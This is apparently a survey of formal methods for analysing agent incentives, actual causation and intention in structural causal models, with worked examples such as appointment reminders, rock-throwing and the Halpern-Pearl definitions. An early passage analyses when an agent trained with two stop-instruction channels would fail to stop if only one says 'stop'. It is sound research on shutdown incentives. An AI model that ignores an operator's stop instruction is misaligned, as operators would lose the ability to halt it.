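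The analyst therefore has to repeat the graphical test after each deletion. A test of accuracy could wrongly suggest that neither variable matters, because hiding either one alone makes no difference. Everitt and colleagues warn that a predictor can gain access to a sensitive attribute through unanticipated correlations, and suggest using value of information to catch such problems early. In the example, the value of information for race is 0.24 once the predictor sees neither school nor postcode, so the predictor would also gain from any close proxy for race that the designers had missed.

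The coin example also shows why claims about incentives to obey an instruction need careful wording. Carey, Lee and Evans (2024) write in *Toward a Complete Criterion for Value of Information in Insoluble Decision Problems* that if no path from a corrective instruction to a decision passes through a material observation, some optimal policies ignore the instruction. If "material" means material in a particular model, the two copies are a counterexample, because neither is material but every optimal policy responds to S. The claim is correct if "material" means that the graph allows the observation to be material.

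Suppose S is an operator's instruction, with 1 for "stop" and 0 for "continue", and the agent receives it through two channels. If the channels always agree in training, all four policies in the table do equally well. If the operator later sends "stop" through the second channel alone, an agent that copies the first channel will continue, and so will an agent that stops only when both channels carry "stop". The second channel may therefore provide no backup.

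Blanking out one channel at random during training would give the agent a reason to use each channel, but it would not determine what the agent does when the channels contradict each other. For the agent to learn to stop in that case, contradictions have to occur in training and the utility has to reward stopping when they do.

### Several decisions

*A Complete Criterion for Value of Information in Soluble Influence Diagrams* (van Merwijk, Carey and Everitt, 2022) extends the test to agents that make several decisions, if the diagram is soluble. A diagram is soluble if its decisions can be ordered so that the agent can choose each one optimally without knowing the policy it followed at earlier ones. Every diagram in which the agent remembers all its past decisions and observations is soluble.

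In a soluble diagram, the analyst deletes nonrequisite links one by one, because each deletion can make another link nonrequisite. Observing a non-decision variable has positive value of information in at least one model with that graph if and only if the variable's link survives. This result excludes links from past decisions. An agent can often fix its first decision in advance, and then it learns nothing by observing that decision later, even if the link is requisite.

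The proof has to deal with cases where a later decision can make up for information the agent lacked at an earlier one. If the agent's only task were to report a coin flip at its second decision, it would not need to see the result at its first. Van Merwijk and colleagues' solution amounts to a game in which two boxes each hide a random bit and a coin flip picks one of the boxes. At its first decision, the agent opens a box. At its second, it names a box and states the bit inside. It scores one point for stating the bit correctly and one for naming the box the coin picked.

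If the agent sees the coin before both decisions, it always scores 2. If it sees the coin only before the second, it opens the wrong box half the time, and in those cases it does best to name the right box and guess the bit. Its overall average score is then 1.75. Seeing the coin at the first decision raises the average by 0.25.

Van Merwijk and colleagues also apply the criterion to an AI system that receives a suggested action from a human at each step, and confirm that every suggestion can have value of information. They leave response incentives in diagrams with several decisions to future work. However, Carey's method of treating the other decisions as ordinary variables can rule out a response incentive in these diagrams, as it can a control incentive.

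Insoluble diagrams are harder to analyze. Suppose an agent sees a coin at its first decision, sees only that first decision when it makes its second, and earns a reward of 1 if the second decision matches the coin. The first decision can serve as a message about the coin, but the agent can interpret it at the second decision only if it knows what policy it followed at the first. Observing the first decision raises the agent's expected reward by 0.5.

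Carey, Lee and Evans prove that every observation can be material in a wide class of graphs that includes this one. In these graphs, every decision can affect utility, and every observation has an open path to utility given the decision it informs and the other observations available at that decision. A path of this kind must also stay open given all the agent's other decisions and observations.

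Outside this class, the agent may be able to recover a missing observation by another route. In one example, a copy of the observation reaches the decision indirectly. Adding a little noise to the copy makes the original useful again, so removing the original lowers the best expected utility from 10.99 to 10.95. In a second example, the agent makes two additional decisions, which it sets to match or differ depending on the missing value. It can then recover the value at the final decision and achieve the maximum of 11 without the observation. The observation might still be material in another model with the same graph, so nobody yet knows whether the strongest existing criterion for insoluble diagrams, which Lee and Bareinboim published in 2020, is complete.

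## How structural models identify the causes of an overdetermined outcome

An incentive test measures what an agent stands to gain or lose. After an appointment, the clinic might also ask whether the email caused this patient to turn up. This is a question of actual causation, which concerns particular events, unlike a general claim such as "smoking causes lung cancer". In a structural causal model, the answer depends on the setting, because the setting and the policy together determine which messages arrived.

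The but-for test implies that the email did not cause the attendance in either the OR model or the backup model, since a text would have brought the patient in anyway. Some theories avoid this result by counting an event as a cause if it belongs to a set of conditions that was enough for the outcome but would not have been enough without it. Others keep the but-for test but apply it with parts of the situation held fixed.

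### Necessary parts of sufficient sets

In 1965 the philosopher J. L. Mackie proposed that a cause is usually an INUS condition, which is an insufficient but necessary part of a condition that is itself unnecessary but sufficient for the result. Mackie's example is a short circuit that burns down a house. The short circuit was not sufficient alone, because the fire also needed flammable material nearby and the absence of a sprinkler. All three together were sufficient, but the other two would not have been sufficient without the short circuit. Other combinations, such as an overturned lamp and a pile of paper, could also have burned the house down.

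The legal scholar Richard Wright developed a similar test for court cases. Under his NESS test, a condition is a cause if it was a necessary element of a sufficient set of conditions that actually held. In the OR model, the email's arrival is enough for attendance whether or not the text arrives, so it forms a sufficient set by itself. It is also necessary to that set, because the set would be empty without it and an empty set is not sufficient. The email is therefore a cause even though the text forms another sufficient set, and the text is a cause for the same reason.

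Wright insists that the sufficiency must be causal. A falling barometer may be enough to infer a storm, but it doesn't produce one. Beckers (2020), in *The Counterfactual NESS Definition of Causation*, argues that structural equations already have the direction this requires, and uses them to state the test formally. A value C = c directly NESS-causes E = e if there are other actual values W = w such that

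- C = c and W = w together make E equal e by E's own equation, whatever values the remaining variables take, and
- W = w alone does not.

An event is also a NESS cause if a chain of direct NESS causes links it to the outcome. This makes the test too broad. Suppose that in the backup model the email fails and the text gets through. The failure triggers the text and the text brings the patient in, so the email's failure is a NESS cause of the attendance, even though the patient would also have come if the email had arrived.

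To exclude such results, Beckers adds a counterfactual condition about paths. The suspected cause must NESS-cause the outcome along some path, and at least one alternative value must not NESS-cause the same outcome along that path or part of it. The email's failure does not qualify. It leads to attendance through the text, but if the email had arrived, it would have led to attendance directly, without using any variable outside that path. An email that arrives does qualify, because it leads to attendance directly and its failure would have done so only through the text.

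An earlier definition by Beckers and Joost Vennekens ignored paths and required only that the alternative value not be a NESS cause of the outcome. It gave the wrong answer in a standard example by the philosopher Christopher Hitchcock. A trainee assassin shoots a victim, while a supervisor stands ready to shoot if the trainee loses his nerve. Not shooting would also have been a NESS cause of the death, because the supervisor would then have shot the victim, so the definition implied that the trainee's shot was not a cause.

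### The Halpern-Pearl definitions

The most influential definitions based on the but-for test come from the computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl. They published one in 2001 and an updated version in 2005. Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, then proposed a simpler one. All three versions have the same outline, in which the suspected cause X can be one variable or several:

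- AC1: X = x and the outcome both actually happened.
- AC2: the outcome depends on X in a suitable counterfactual test.
- AC3: X is minimal, so no smaller set of its variables passes AC1 and AC2.

Without AC3, if dropping a lit cigarette caused a fire, then so did dropping the cigarette and sneezing.

The versions differ only in AC2. In the original, the analyst divides the variables into two groups, W and Z, with X in Z. The analyst then picks an alternative value x′ for X and any values w for W, whether or not W actually had them. If the outcome is that utility equals u in setting ε, the test has two parts:

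$\text{(a)}\quad U_{X=x',\,W=w}(\varepsilon) \neq u$

$\text{(b)}\quad U_{X=x,\,W=w,\,Z'=z}(\varepsilon) = u \ \text{ for every subset } Z' \text{ of } Z$

where z stands for the actual values. Part (a) is the but-for test in an altered situation. Part (b) requires that X, at its actual value, still secures the outcome in that situation, even when the analyst restores other variables in Z to what they actually were.

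The original definition turned out to be too permissive. In an example by Mark Hopkins and Pearl, a prisoner dies if A loads a gun and B fires it, or if C loads and fires a gun. A loads B's gun, B doesn't shoot, and C does. Under the original definition, A's loading is a cause of the death because the analyst may consider a situation in which B shoots and C doesn't. The 2005 update requires part (b) to hold even if the analyst changes only some of the variables in W. If the analyst changes only C's action, nobody shoots and the prisoner lives even though A loaded the gun, so A's loading is not a cause.

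The modified definition allows the analyst to hold variables only at their actual values, written w\*:

$U_{X=x',\,W=w^*}(\varepsilon) \neq u$

Part (b) is no longer needed, because setting other variables to their actual values cannot change the outcome while X also keeps its actual value. When X contains several variables, Halpern calls each of them part of a cause. He proves that anything that is part of a cause under the modified definition is a cause under both earlier ones. The reverse doesn't hold, but every but-for cause is a cause under all three definitions.

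### Two fires and two rocks

Lightning strikes a dry forest just as an arsonist drops a lit match, and the forest burns down. If the fire needed both, each is a but-for cause and all three definitions agree, but the definitions disagree if either alone was enough.

Under the original and updated definitions, the analyst can suppose that the arsonist dropped no match. The fire then depends on the lightning, so the lightning is a cause, and by the same reasoning so is the match. Under the modified definition, the analyst can hold the match fixed only at its actual value, which is that the arsonist dropped it. The fire then occurs with or without the lightning, so the lightning is not a cause by itself. Removing both prevents the fire, so the lightning and the match together are the cause, and each is part of it. Halpern sees this as an advantage because it distinguishes a fire with two sufficient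 causes from one with two necessary causes, though he grants that calling each a cause in its own right also has its appeal.

In the second example, Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's arrives first and shatters it. Billy's throw was accurate and would have shattered the bottle otherwise. The model has variables for whether each of them throws (ST and BT), whether each rock hits the intact bottle (SH and BH), and whether the bottle shatters (BS):

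$SH = ST, \quad BH = BT \text{ and not } SH, \quad BS = SH \text{ or } BH$

Both children throw, but only Suzy's rock hits the bottle, so SH is 1 and BH is 0. To test Suzy's throw under the modified definition, the analyst holds BH at 0 and sets ST to 0. Neither rock then hits and the bottle stays whole, so Suzy's throw is a cause. Setting BT to 0 doesn't change the outcome, whatever else the analyst holds fixed, because Suzy's rock still hits. The two throws together fail AC3 because Suzy's throw is already a cause by itself, so Billy's throw is not part of any cause.

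The original definition gives the same results, and its part (b) rules out Billy's throw as a cause. If Suzy doesn't throw, whether the bottle shatters depends on whether Billy throws. But part (b) also requires the analyst to consider restoring BH to 0, and then the bottle survives even though Billy throws.

### Applying the definitions to the reminders

The OR model has the same outcome equation as the fire with two sufficient causes. If X1 is set to 0, the patient still turns up because X2 is 1, and the analyst may not set X2 to a different value when testing X1 alone. Utility changes only if both messages change, so under the modified definition the two messages are jointly the cause.

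In the backup model, the email arrives, so X1 is 1 and the backup text B is 0. Setting X1 to 0 would normally trigger the text, but the analyst may hold B at its actual value of 0, and then the patient stays away. X1 is therefore a cause by itself. The unsent text is not part of any cause, because when X1 is 1 the patient turns up regardless of B.

| Event in the setting where no message fails | But-for test | NESS | Original definition | Modified definition |
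|---|---|---|---|---|
| OR model: each message arrives | No | Cause | Cause | Part of a joint cause |
| AND model: each message arrives | Cause | Cause | Cause | Cause |
| Backup model: email arrives | No | Cause | Cause | Cause |
| Backup model: text stays unsent | No | No | No | No |

The decision to send the reminder is a but-for cause in all three models, so it is a cause under every definition.

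For the backup model, the joint incentive test and the modified definition use the same calculation, which sets X1 to 0 while B stays at 0. The incentive test counts this as a test of both variables, so its minimal set is the pair. Under the modified definition, X1 is the cause and the analyst only holds B fixed.

The difference is useful when messages can fail. If each message works with probability 0.9, the OR and backup models have the same losses under the incentive test, but the text is a cause of attendance far more often in one model than in the other.

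| | OR model | Backup model |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the email is at least part of a cause of attendance | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Chance that the text is at least part of a cause of attendance | 0.9 | 0.09 |

In the OR model, the text is at least part of a cause whenever it arrives. In the backup model, it can be a cause only when the email has failed and the text works, which has probability 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09. These probabilities show which message caused the outcome, but the losses are still needed to show how much worse the system would do without that message.

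### What depends on the choice of variables

Halpern and Hitchcock (2013), in *Graded Causation and Defaults*, point out that the graph cannot distinguish a fire that needs only one source (the OR model) from one that needs both (the AND model), because it has arrows from lightning and match to fire in either case. The equation for the fire specifies whether one source is enough or both are needed.

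In the rock-throwing example, a correct equation isn't enough to identify the cause. Suppose the analyst leaves out the variables for which rock hits, SH and BH, and writes only BS = ST or BT. This equation correctly predicts what happens if either child doesn't throw. But it has the same form as the equation for the fire with two sufficient causes, so under the modified definition Suzy's and Billy's throws are each part of a joint cause. Without SH and BH, no definition that uses only the equations and actual values can distinguish this preemption from overdetermination.

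The reminder example has the same weakness. Leaving the text out of the diagram turns the equation for attendance into U = X1 or D in both the backup and OR models. The analyst can no longer hold the text at 0, so removing the email does not change attendance. The decision D is a but-for cause by itself, so AC3 also rules out the pair of X1 and D. The email was a cause in the full backup model and part of a cause in the full OR model, but it is neither once the text is left out. Under the original definition, the email remains a cause because the analyst may set D to 0.

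Adding variables can also change which events count as causes. Halpern adds three variables to the model of the fire with two sufficient causes, one each for a fire started by lightning alone, by the match alone, and by both. If the analyst holds the first two at 0, removing either the lightning or the match prevents the fire, so each is a cause by itself. If the analyst adds only the variable for a fire started by the match alone, the lightning is a cause and the match is not part of one. The equations then have the form of the backup model, with the match as the backup, although the situation being modeled has not changed.

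Halpern defends this as a feature, arguing that a variable belongs in the model only if the analyst cares about the difference it records. That is reasonable for someone choosing how to describe a fire, but less satisfactory for someone who wants to know which of two events caused it, because the answer then depends partly on what the analyst cared about beforehand.

A railway switch shows how far this can go. In an example by the philosopher Ned Hall, an engineer flips a switch, so a train takes the right-hand track instead of the left. The tracks rejoin, and the train arrives exactly as it would have done otherwise. Halpern compares three models of the story:

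| Variables between switch and arrival | Is the flip a cause under the modified definition? | Under the original definition? |
|---|---|---|
| One variable for which track the train takes | No | No |
| One variable per track for whether it is blocked | No | Yes |
| One variable per track for whether the train uses it | Yes | Yes |

In the last model, the analyst can hold "the train uses the left track" at 0 and then set the switch to the left, which leaves the train on neither track.

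### Trumping and the choice of values

The range of values that a variable can take also matters. A major and a sergeant both order their soldiers to advance, and the soldiers advance. Soldiers obey the higher-ranking officer when orders conflict, so many people consider the major's order the cause. The philosopher Jonathan Schaffer called this kind of case trumping in 2000. It differs from ordinary preemption because the soldiers hear both orders in full, so nothing cuts off the sergeant's order.

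Suppose each officer can only order an advance or stay silent. The soldiers advance if either officer gives the order, so the model has the OR equation again, and both orders are parts of a joint cause under the modified definition. Now suppose each officer could also have ordered a retreat. The major's order is then a but-for cause, because the soldiers would have retreated if the major had ordered a retreat. Changing the sergeant's order makes no difference as long as the major still orders an advance. Adding a value that neither officer used is enough to make the model's result match the intuition that only the major's order caused the advance.

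Under the original and updated definitions, the sergeant's order remains a cause even with the third value, because the analyst may suppose that the major stays silent. To exclude it, the model needs another variable for whether the sergeant's order takes effect. This variable is 0 in the actual situation, and restoring it to 0 rules out the sergeant's order as a cause, just as restoring BH to 0 ruled out Billy's throw.

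### Different verdicts on the same equations

In a case that Hitchcock adapted from Eric Hiddleston, an assassin decides at the last minute not to poison a victim's coffee. A bodyguard has already put in an antidote that would have neutralised any poison. The victim drinks the coffee and survives. Most people would deny that the antidote caused the victim to survive, since there was no poison to neutralise.

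Let R be 1 if the assassin refrains and A be 1 if the bodyguard adds the antidote. The victim survives if R or A is 1, and in this case both are 1. The equation has the same form as the one for the fire, and the values match the case where both sources of the fire are present.

| | Forest fire | Poisoned coffee |
|---|---|---|
| One sufficient condition, actual value 1 | Lightning strikes | Assassin refrains |
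| Another sufficient condition, actual value 1 | Arsonist drops a match | Bodyguard adds antidote |
| Outcome | Forest burns | Victim survives |
| Common intuition about the second condition | A cause | Not a cause |

Any definition that uses only the equations and actual values must treat the match and the antidote alike. Both are causes under the original and updated definitions, and both are parts of a joint cause under the modified one. Halpern and Hitchcock call this the problem of isomorphism. Halpern had already concluded in *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures* (2008) that causality must involve more than structural equations.

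An extra variable seems to separate the two stories. Let N be 1 if the antidote neutralises some poison, so that the victim survives if the assassin refrains (R = 1) or N is 1. If the analyst holds N at 0 and has the assassin poison the coffee, the victim dies, so refraining is a cause by itself and the antidote is not part of any cause. But the analyst can add a matching variable to the fire story, for a fire started by the match alone, and the equations are identical again. Nothing in the equations justifies adding the variable to only one story.

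Halpern and Hitchcock's own solution adds information about what is normal. They rank possible worlds by normality, which can reflect what usually happens, what people are supposed to do or how things are designed to work. A counterfactual world can show that something is a cause only if it is at least as normal as the actual world. In the antidote example, the relevant world is one in which the assassin poisons the coffee and the bodyguard adds nothing. That world is less normal than the actual one, so it can't show that the antidote was a cause. The relevant world in the fire example has no lightning and no arson, which is normal, so it does count.

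The normality ranking also resolves a variant that all three definitions get wrong on their own. The assassin poisons the coffee, but only because the bodyguard has added the antidote and the assassin wants to make the bodyguard look good. If the analyst holds the poison fixed and removes the antidote, the victim dies, so the antidote counts as a cause of the victim's survival under all three definitions. But without the antidote, the assassin would not have poisoned the coffee, and the victim would have survived anyway. Halpern argues that a world in which the assassin poisons the coffee without the antidote contradicts the story and is too abnormal to count.

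Normality can also explain why people disagree about causes. A homeowner's flowers die in hot, dry weather while she is away and her neighbour fails to water them. Rain or watering would have saved the flowers, but some philosophers consider only the weather a cause. Halpern and Hitchcock suggest that people can agree on the equations but rank the worlds differently by how normal they are. They also use this ranking to grade some causes as better than others. They cite experiments in which norms affected people's causal judgements.

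One objection is that the normality ranking is not in the equations, and no intervention on the system would reveal it. Halpern and Hitchcock accept this and leave open which considerations should determine the ranking. Two analysts with the same data and the same model can therefore name different causes. The ranking also doesn't always help. In the railway model with variables for blocked tracks, it stops the flip from being a cause of the train's arrival under the original definition, because a blocked track is abnormal. But Halpern reports Schumacher's objection that if both tracks are actually blocked, the flip becomes a cause of the train not arriving. Showing this requires imagining one track unblocked, which the ranking permits because an unblocked track is more normal than a blocked one. The modified definition avoids this result without any ranking.

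Beckers (2026), in *Difference-Making without Making a Difference*, criticizes on related grounds the philosophers Holger Andreas and Mario Günther, who have proposed seven definitions of actual causation in seven papers. Under the latest definition, the analyst starts from a partial description that leaves open both the suspected cause and the effect, then adds the cause and checks whether the effect follows. For the trainee assassin, the description keeps the fact that the supervisor didn't shoot. It must drop the supervisor's readiness to shoot, because the two facts together would imply that the trainee shot. Andreas and Günther allow an analyst to drop such a fact only if it is "deviant", for example because it violates a moral norm, as being ready to commit murder does.

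Beckers replaces the assassins with surgeons. A trainee surgeon saves a patient, while a supervisor stands ready to operate if the trainee loses her nerve. The equations are the same as before, and the trainee again seems to be the cause. But the supervisor's readiness now conforms to a norm, so the analyst cannot drop it and must conclude that the trainee's operation is not a cause of the patient's survival. Information about norms was meant to distinguish stories with matching equations, but here it leads to different verdicts on two stories that most people would judge alike.

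Beckers also proves that this definition is equivalent to a counterfactual one, based on what would have happened without the cause, although Andreas and Günther present theirs as an alternative to counterfactual accounts. The choice between the two kinds of definition therefore can't determine what counts as a cause in any of these cases.

Judgments about normality don't affect the incentive tests, which use only the equations, the probabilities and the agent's policy. Two stories that match in these respects have the same incentives, even if people describe their causes differently. An analyst may need a view about normality to say which mediator caused an outcome, but not to determine whether the agent has an ICI.

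### Evidence that a cause was preempted

Dyrkolbotn (2017), in *On Preemption and Overdetermination in Formal Theories of Causality*, defines overdetermination and preemption in a way that works with any theory of causation. Given a theory that lists the causes of an outcome in a model:

- An overdetermining cause is on the list but is not a but-for cause.
- A putative cause would be a but-for cause if some of the listed causes had different values and some of the other variables kept their actual ones.
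- A preempted cause is a putative cause that is not on the list.

If parts of causes are counted as causes, both messages in the OR model are overdetermining causes under the modified Halpern-Pearl definition. Billy's throw is a preempted cause because it does not count as a cause under this definition but would have been a but-for cause if Suzy had not thrown.

Dyrkolbotn then argues for a "principle of presumption", under which a putative cause should count as a cause unless some variable that is not itself a cause shows that it was preempted. BH is such a variable for Billy's throw. The throw could make a difference only if BH changed from 0 to 1, and BH's actual value of 0 means that his rock never hit the intact bottle.

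The modified definition violates the principle in a poisoning case. Jane gives Bob half a lethal dose, Julie gives him a full one, and he dies. If Julie could have given nothing, half a dose or a full dose, her action is a but-for cause, since Bob would have survived Jane's half dose alone. Jane's action is not part of any cause, because Bob would have died without it and AC3 rules out the pair of actions. But no variable in the model represents anything blocking Jane's poison. For her action to make a difference, only Julie's dose would have to change, and that dose is itself a cause.

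The result also depends on options that nobody took. If Julie could only have given half a dose or a full one, neither woman's action is a but-for cause, but the two together are a joint cause. Jane's action then becomes part of the cause, even though the death happened in exactly the same way. If Mary and Mia replace Julie and each give 99% of a lethal dose, Jane's half dose is again part of a cause, though it is a smaller share of the poison. In the trumping case, an unused option, the order to retreat, also changed the verdict, and there it was an improvement. Here it is hard to see why Julie's other options should matter.

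Halpern discusses a similar case, in which one company dumps 100 kilograms of a pollutant into a river, another dumps 60, and 80 are enough to kill the fish. Only the larger polluter is a cause under the modified definition. Halpern says it is unclear what the right answer is, and suggests using degrees of responsibility and blame.

Dyrkolbotn also objects to the test that makes Suzy's throw a cause. The test relies on a situation in which Suzy doesn't throw, Billy throws accurately, and his rock still doesn't hit. The equations make this impossible unless someone intervenes on BH. The test for the email in the backup model likewise relies on a situation in which the email fails and the backup text isn't sent. Dyrkolbotn prefers to explain Billy's exclusion by the evidence in BH that his throw was blocked. He describes a class of "empirical" theories that list exactly those putative causes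 for which there is no such evidence, but he doesn't choose one of them and leaves the study of the class to future work. Under this principle, the analyst has to include the variable that records the blocking, or else treat a preempted cause as a real one.

### When the model itself is uncertain

Beckers (2025), in *Actual Causation and Nondeterministic Causal Models*, starts from the purpose of causal claims, whereas most of these arguments test a definition against intuitions about stories. Someone who learns a model from experiments usually adopts the simplest one that fits the results, but cannot be sure that it includes every possibility. The true model might have fewer arrows and equations that allow more outcomes. Being told that one event caused another can rule out models in which no causal path connects the two.

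Beckers therefore uses nondeterministic models, in which an equation may allow several values. To simplify a model, the analyst deletes an arrow from a cause to its effect and lets the effect take any value that the cause could have given it. An arrow can be deleted only if no other directed path connects the two variables. An event is an actual cause if the outcome might have been different without that event, either in the original model or in at least one simplified version.

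In the rock-throwing example, the analyst deletes the arrow from Billy's hit to the bottle. The bottle still shatters if Suzy's rock hits it, but may or may not shatter if her rock doesn't. The bottle might therefore have survived without Suzy's throw, so her throw is a cause. Billy's throw is not a cause, because it makes no difference in the full model and the other permitted deletions cut the path from his throw to the bottle.

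In the backup model, deleting the arrow from the text to attendance makes the email a cause in the same way. In the OR model, the analyst can delete either message's arrow, which makes the other message a cause. Each message is therefore a cause by itself, as under the NESS test, and not just part of a joint cause. The method avoids the impossible situation that Dyrkolbotn objects to, because the analyst doesn't have to suppose that an accurate rock misses, only that its effect on the bottle is unknown. The method still needs the variables for the hits, because in the model with only BS = ST or BT, the analyst can delete either arrow, and both throws are causes.

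### Computing causal explanations

These definitions are easy to check by hand for two messages but hard to check for large systems, because the analyst may have to try every combination of variables to hold fixed. Halpern proves that deciding whether a single variable's value is a cause is NP-complete under the modified definition, so no known method is fast for every large model.

*A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (Urbaniak, Witty and colleagues, 2026) replaces the search with sampling. Its example is a bank that checks the credit scores of male applicants and rejects everyone else outright. Alice has bad credit, and the bank rejects her. If she were a man, the bank would have checked her score and rejected her anyway. Better credit would not have helped, because the bank would not have looked at it. So neither her gender nor her credit is a but-for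 cause. The equations have the form of the backup model, with a failed credit check as the backup route to rejection. If the analyst holds fixed that Alice did not fail a check, changing her gender gets her the loan, so her gender is the cause.

Their method, probabilistic causal impact, gives each variable a score instead of a yes or no. It repeats the following steps many times:

1. Draw values for the random inputs, a set of suspected causes that includes the variable of interest, and a set of other variables to hold at their actual values.
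2. Run the model with the suspected causes at their actual values.
3. Run it again with the same random inputs and the same variables held fixed, but with the suspected causes changed.
4. Score how well the first run reproduces the actual outcome and how far the second departs from it.

The variable's score is the average over all repetitions. In a version of the example where the bank checks 20% of women and 90% of men, Alice's gender scores 0.263 and her credit 0.199. If the method never holds the failed check fixed, her gender scores 0.210 and her credit 0.240. SHAP, a widely used method for explaining predictions, also ranks her credit higher.

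Urbaniak and colleagues tested the method on an artificial model with an overdetermined outcome, a preempted cause, a cause that was both necessary and sufficient, and an irrelevant variable. The scores agreed with actual causation in all ten checks, and the active cause scored higher than the preempted one. In a separate speed test, an exhaustive search exceeded its one-hour limit at about 17 variables, while sampling reached between 73 and 145 variables, depending on the configuration. With some variables held fixed, sampling identified the right causes more than 85% of the time up to about 60 variables.

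The method needs a full causal model that can simulate counterfactuals, so any mistake in the choice of variables carries over into its results. Averaging can also give a real cause a very low score. Under the modified definition, something is a cause if even one set of fixed variables reveals its effect, but that set may be one of many that the method averages over. Suppose the backup model had ten backup texts instead of one, each sent if the email fails and each sufficient for attendance. Removing the email then changes attendance only if the method holds all ten texts at 0. If the method gives every set of texts the same weight, this happens in an average of one draw out of 1,024. The email is still a cause, but its score is close to zero, and a small sample could miss it. Urbaniak and colleagues acknowledge this risk and note that the analyst can reduce it by drawing more samples or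 by changing how often the method selects each set. They also prove that, under certain conditions, a variable's exact score is positive if and only if it is an actual cause in Halpern's sense.

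## Defining what an agent intends

An instrumental control incentive (ICI) has to appear under every optimal policy, so it describes a decision problem rather than any particular agent. Intention concerns why a particular agent chose a particular policy. Those reasons depend on the agent's beliefs, so the SCIM now represents the world as the agent sees it.

In an example from Ward and colleagues, Bob sets fire to his garage to collect the insurance, knowing that the fire will also destroy Alice's car. If the insurance money had been certain to arrive anyway, Bob would not have lit the fire, so he intended to collect the money. If the car had been certain to be destroyed anyway, he would still have lit the fire, so he did not intend to destroy it. The definitions below share the idea that an agent intends an outcome if guaranteeing it would make some other action at least as good. Lawyers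 call this direct intent. Indirect intent also covers side effects that were almost certain, such as the passengers' deaths when someone blows up a plane for the insurance.

*Towards Responsible AI* (2025) describes agreeing on a formal definition of intention as an open problem, and reports that a standard textbook on multi-agent systems calls trying to find one "the road to hell". An older approach builds agents from beliefs, desires and intentions. Ward and colleagues object that such frameworks usually treat intention as a basic concept, which makes them hard to apply to a system that learned its behaviour from data.

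### Guaranteeing several outcomes at once

Suppose Louis plants a bomb at a table where Rufus and Sibella are about to have lunch. He gains 50 units of utility from each death. If Rufus were going to die of a heart attack anyway, Louis would still plant the bomb to kill Sibella, and if Sibella were going to die anyway, he would still plant it to kill Rufus. If we tested his intent by guaranteeing one death at a time and checking whether he would still plant the bomb, we would conclude that he intended neither death.

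Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, use this example to argue for testing sets of variables. Stated for policies, their definition is that an agent following π intends to affect a variable if it belongs to a set Z such that

$E_{\pi}[U] \leq \max_{\pi' \in R} E_{\pi'}[U_{Z_{\pi}}]$

and no smaller subset of Z satisfies the same condition. The intervention gives every variable in Z the value it would have had under π, while the agent follows an alternative policy π′ from a reference set R. Planting the bomb is worth 100 to Louis. Doing nothing is worth 50 if one death is guaranteed and 100 if both are, so the two deaths form a minimal set and he intends both.

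The choice of reference set can change which outcomes an agent counts as intending. Daniel, a philanthropist, gains one unit of utility for every school or clinic he supports and loses one unit in overhead if he runs any programme. One programme supports 5 schools and 4 clinics, for a utility of 8. The other supports 2 schools and 5 clinics, for a utility of 6. Doing nothing has a utility of 0, so he chooses the first programme.

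If R contains both alternatives, guaranteeing the 5 schools raises the other programme to 9, so Daniel intends to affect only the schools. If R contains only doing nothing, guaranteeing the schools gives 5, the clinics 4 and both 9, so he intends to affect both. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner prefer this result and suggest comparing an action with a natural default, and sometimes also with whatever society regards as the moral choice. But the schools adequately explain why Daniel preferred one programme to the other. An analyst explaining an agent's reasons therefore has to say which alternative the action is being compared with.

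An agent can intend to affect a variable without intending the value that results. A surgeon who operates on a patient with lung cancer intends to affect whether the patient lives, but does not intend the patient's death, even if the operation causes it. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner add that an agent intends to bring about a particular value only if no other value that might result from its action has a higher expected utility.

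### The user who falls asleep

This last condition causes trouble when luck produces the best result. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a recommender can show suitable or unsuitable videos. A user who is awake watches suitable videos, which earns 1, and ignores unsuitable ones, which earns 0. One user in ten falls asleep with the app running, whichever kind is playing, and this earns 5. Suitable videos therefore earn 1.4 on average and unsuitable ones 0.5.

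A recommender shows suitable videos and intends to affect what the user does. It chooses suitable videos only so that the user will watch while awake. The best thing the user might do is fall asleep, but the recommender cannot influence whether that happens. By Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition, the recommender intends the user to fall asleep and does not intend the user to watch while awake. Ward and colleagues use a version of this case to argue that the definition is wrong about both outcomes.

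Their solution is to guarantee an outcome only in some settings. For each variable in Z, the analyst chooses a set of settings in which to impose the value from the agent's actual policy. In all other settings the variable follows its usual equation. If W stands for these choices, the condition becomes

$E_{\pi}[U] \leq E_{\pi'}[U_{Z_{\pi|W}}]$

for some alternative π′ in the reference set. The agent intentionally causes a variable's value in a setting if the variable belongs to Z, the setting is one of those chosen for it, and the analyst cannot drop any variable or setting without breaking the condition.

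For the recommender, guaranteeing that awake users watch raises the value of unsuitable videos from 0.5 to 1.4. Guaranteeing that sleeping users sleep adds nothing because they would have slept anyway, so the minimality requirement excludes the settings where users are asleep. The recommender therefore intends users to watch, but only in the settings where they are awake.

### Adding control and taking it away

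Carey points out that the guarantee can also run in the opposite direction. Take a policy π\* and a worse policy π′. Additive intent gives the worse policy the better one's effects on a set of variables:

$E_{\pi'}[U_{Z_{\pi^*}}] \geq E_{\pi^*}[U]$

Subtractive intent takes those effects away from the better policy:

$E_{\pi^*}[U_{Z_{\pi'}}] \leq E_{\pi'}[U]$

In both cases Z must be minimal, and the agent intends to influence every variable in Z. A graph with one decision admits either kind of intent under the same condition as an ICI.

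In the three reminder models, sending a reminder is the better policy, with a utility of 1, and sending nothing is the worse one, with a utility of 0. Under Carey's definitions, a set passes the additive test if it raises the utility of sending nothing to 1, and the subtractive test if losing it lowers the utility of sending a reminder to 0.

| Model | Variables changed | Nothing sent, but these variables as after a reminder | Reminder sent, but these variables as after nothing | Additive intent on this set | Subtractive intent on this set |
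|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OR | X1 or X2 alone | 1 | 1 | Yes | No |
| OR | Both | 1 | 0 | No, not minimal | Yes |
| AND | X1 or X2 alone | 0 | 0 | No | Yes |
| AND | Both | 1 | 0 | Yes | No, not minimal |
| Backup | X1 alone | 1 | 1 | Yes | No |
| Backup | B alone | 0 | 1 | No | No |
| Backup | Both | 1 | 0 | No, not minimal | Yes |

Additive intent identifies the smallest sets of effects that are sufficient for the better policy's success. Subtractive intent identifies the smallest sets that the better policy cannot succeed without. In the OR model, either message alone is sufficient, so additive intent identifies each message separately and subtractive intent identifies the pair. In the AND model, both messages are necessary, so the results are reversed.

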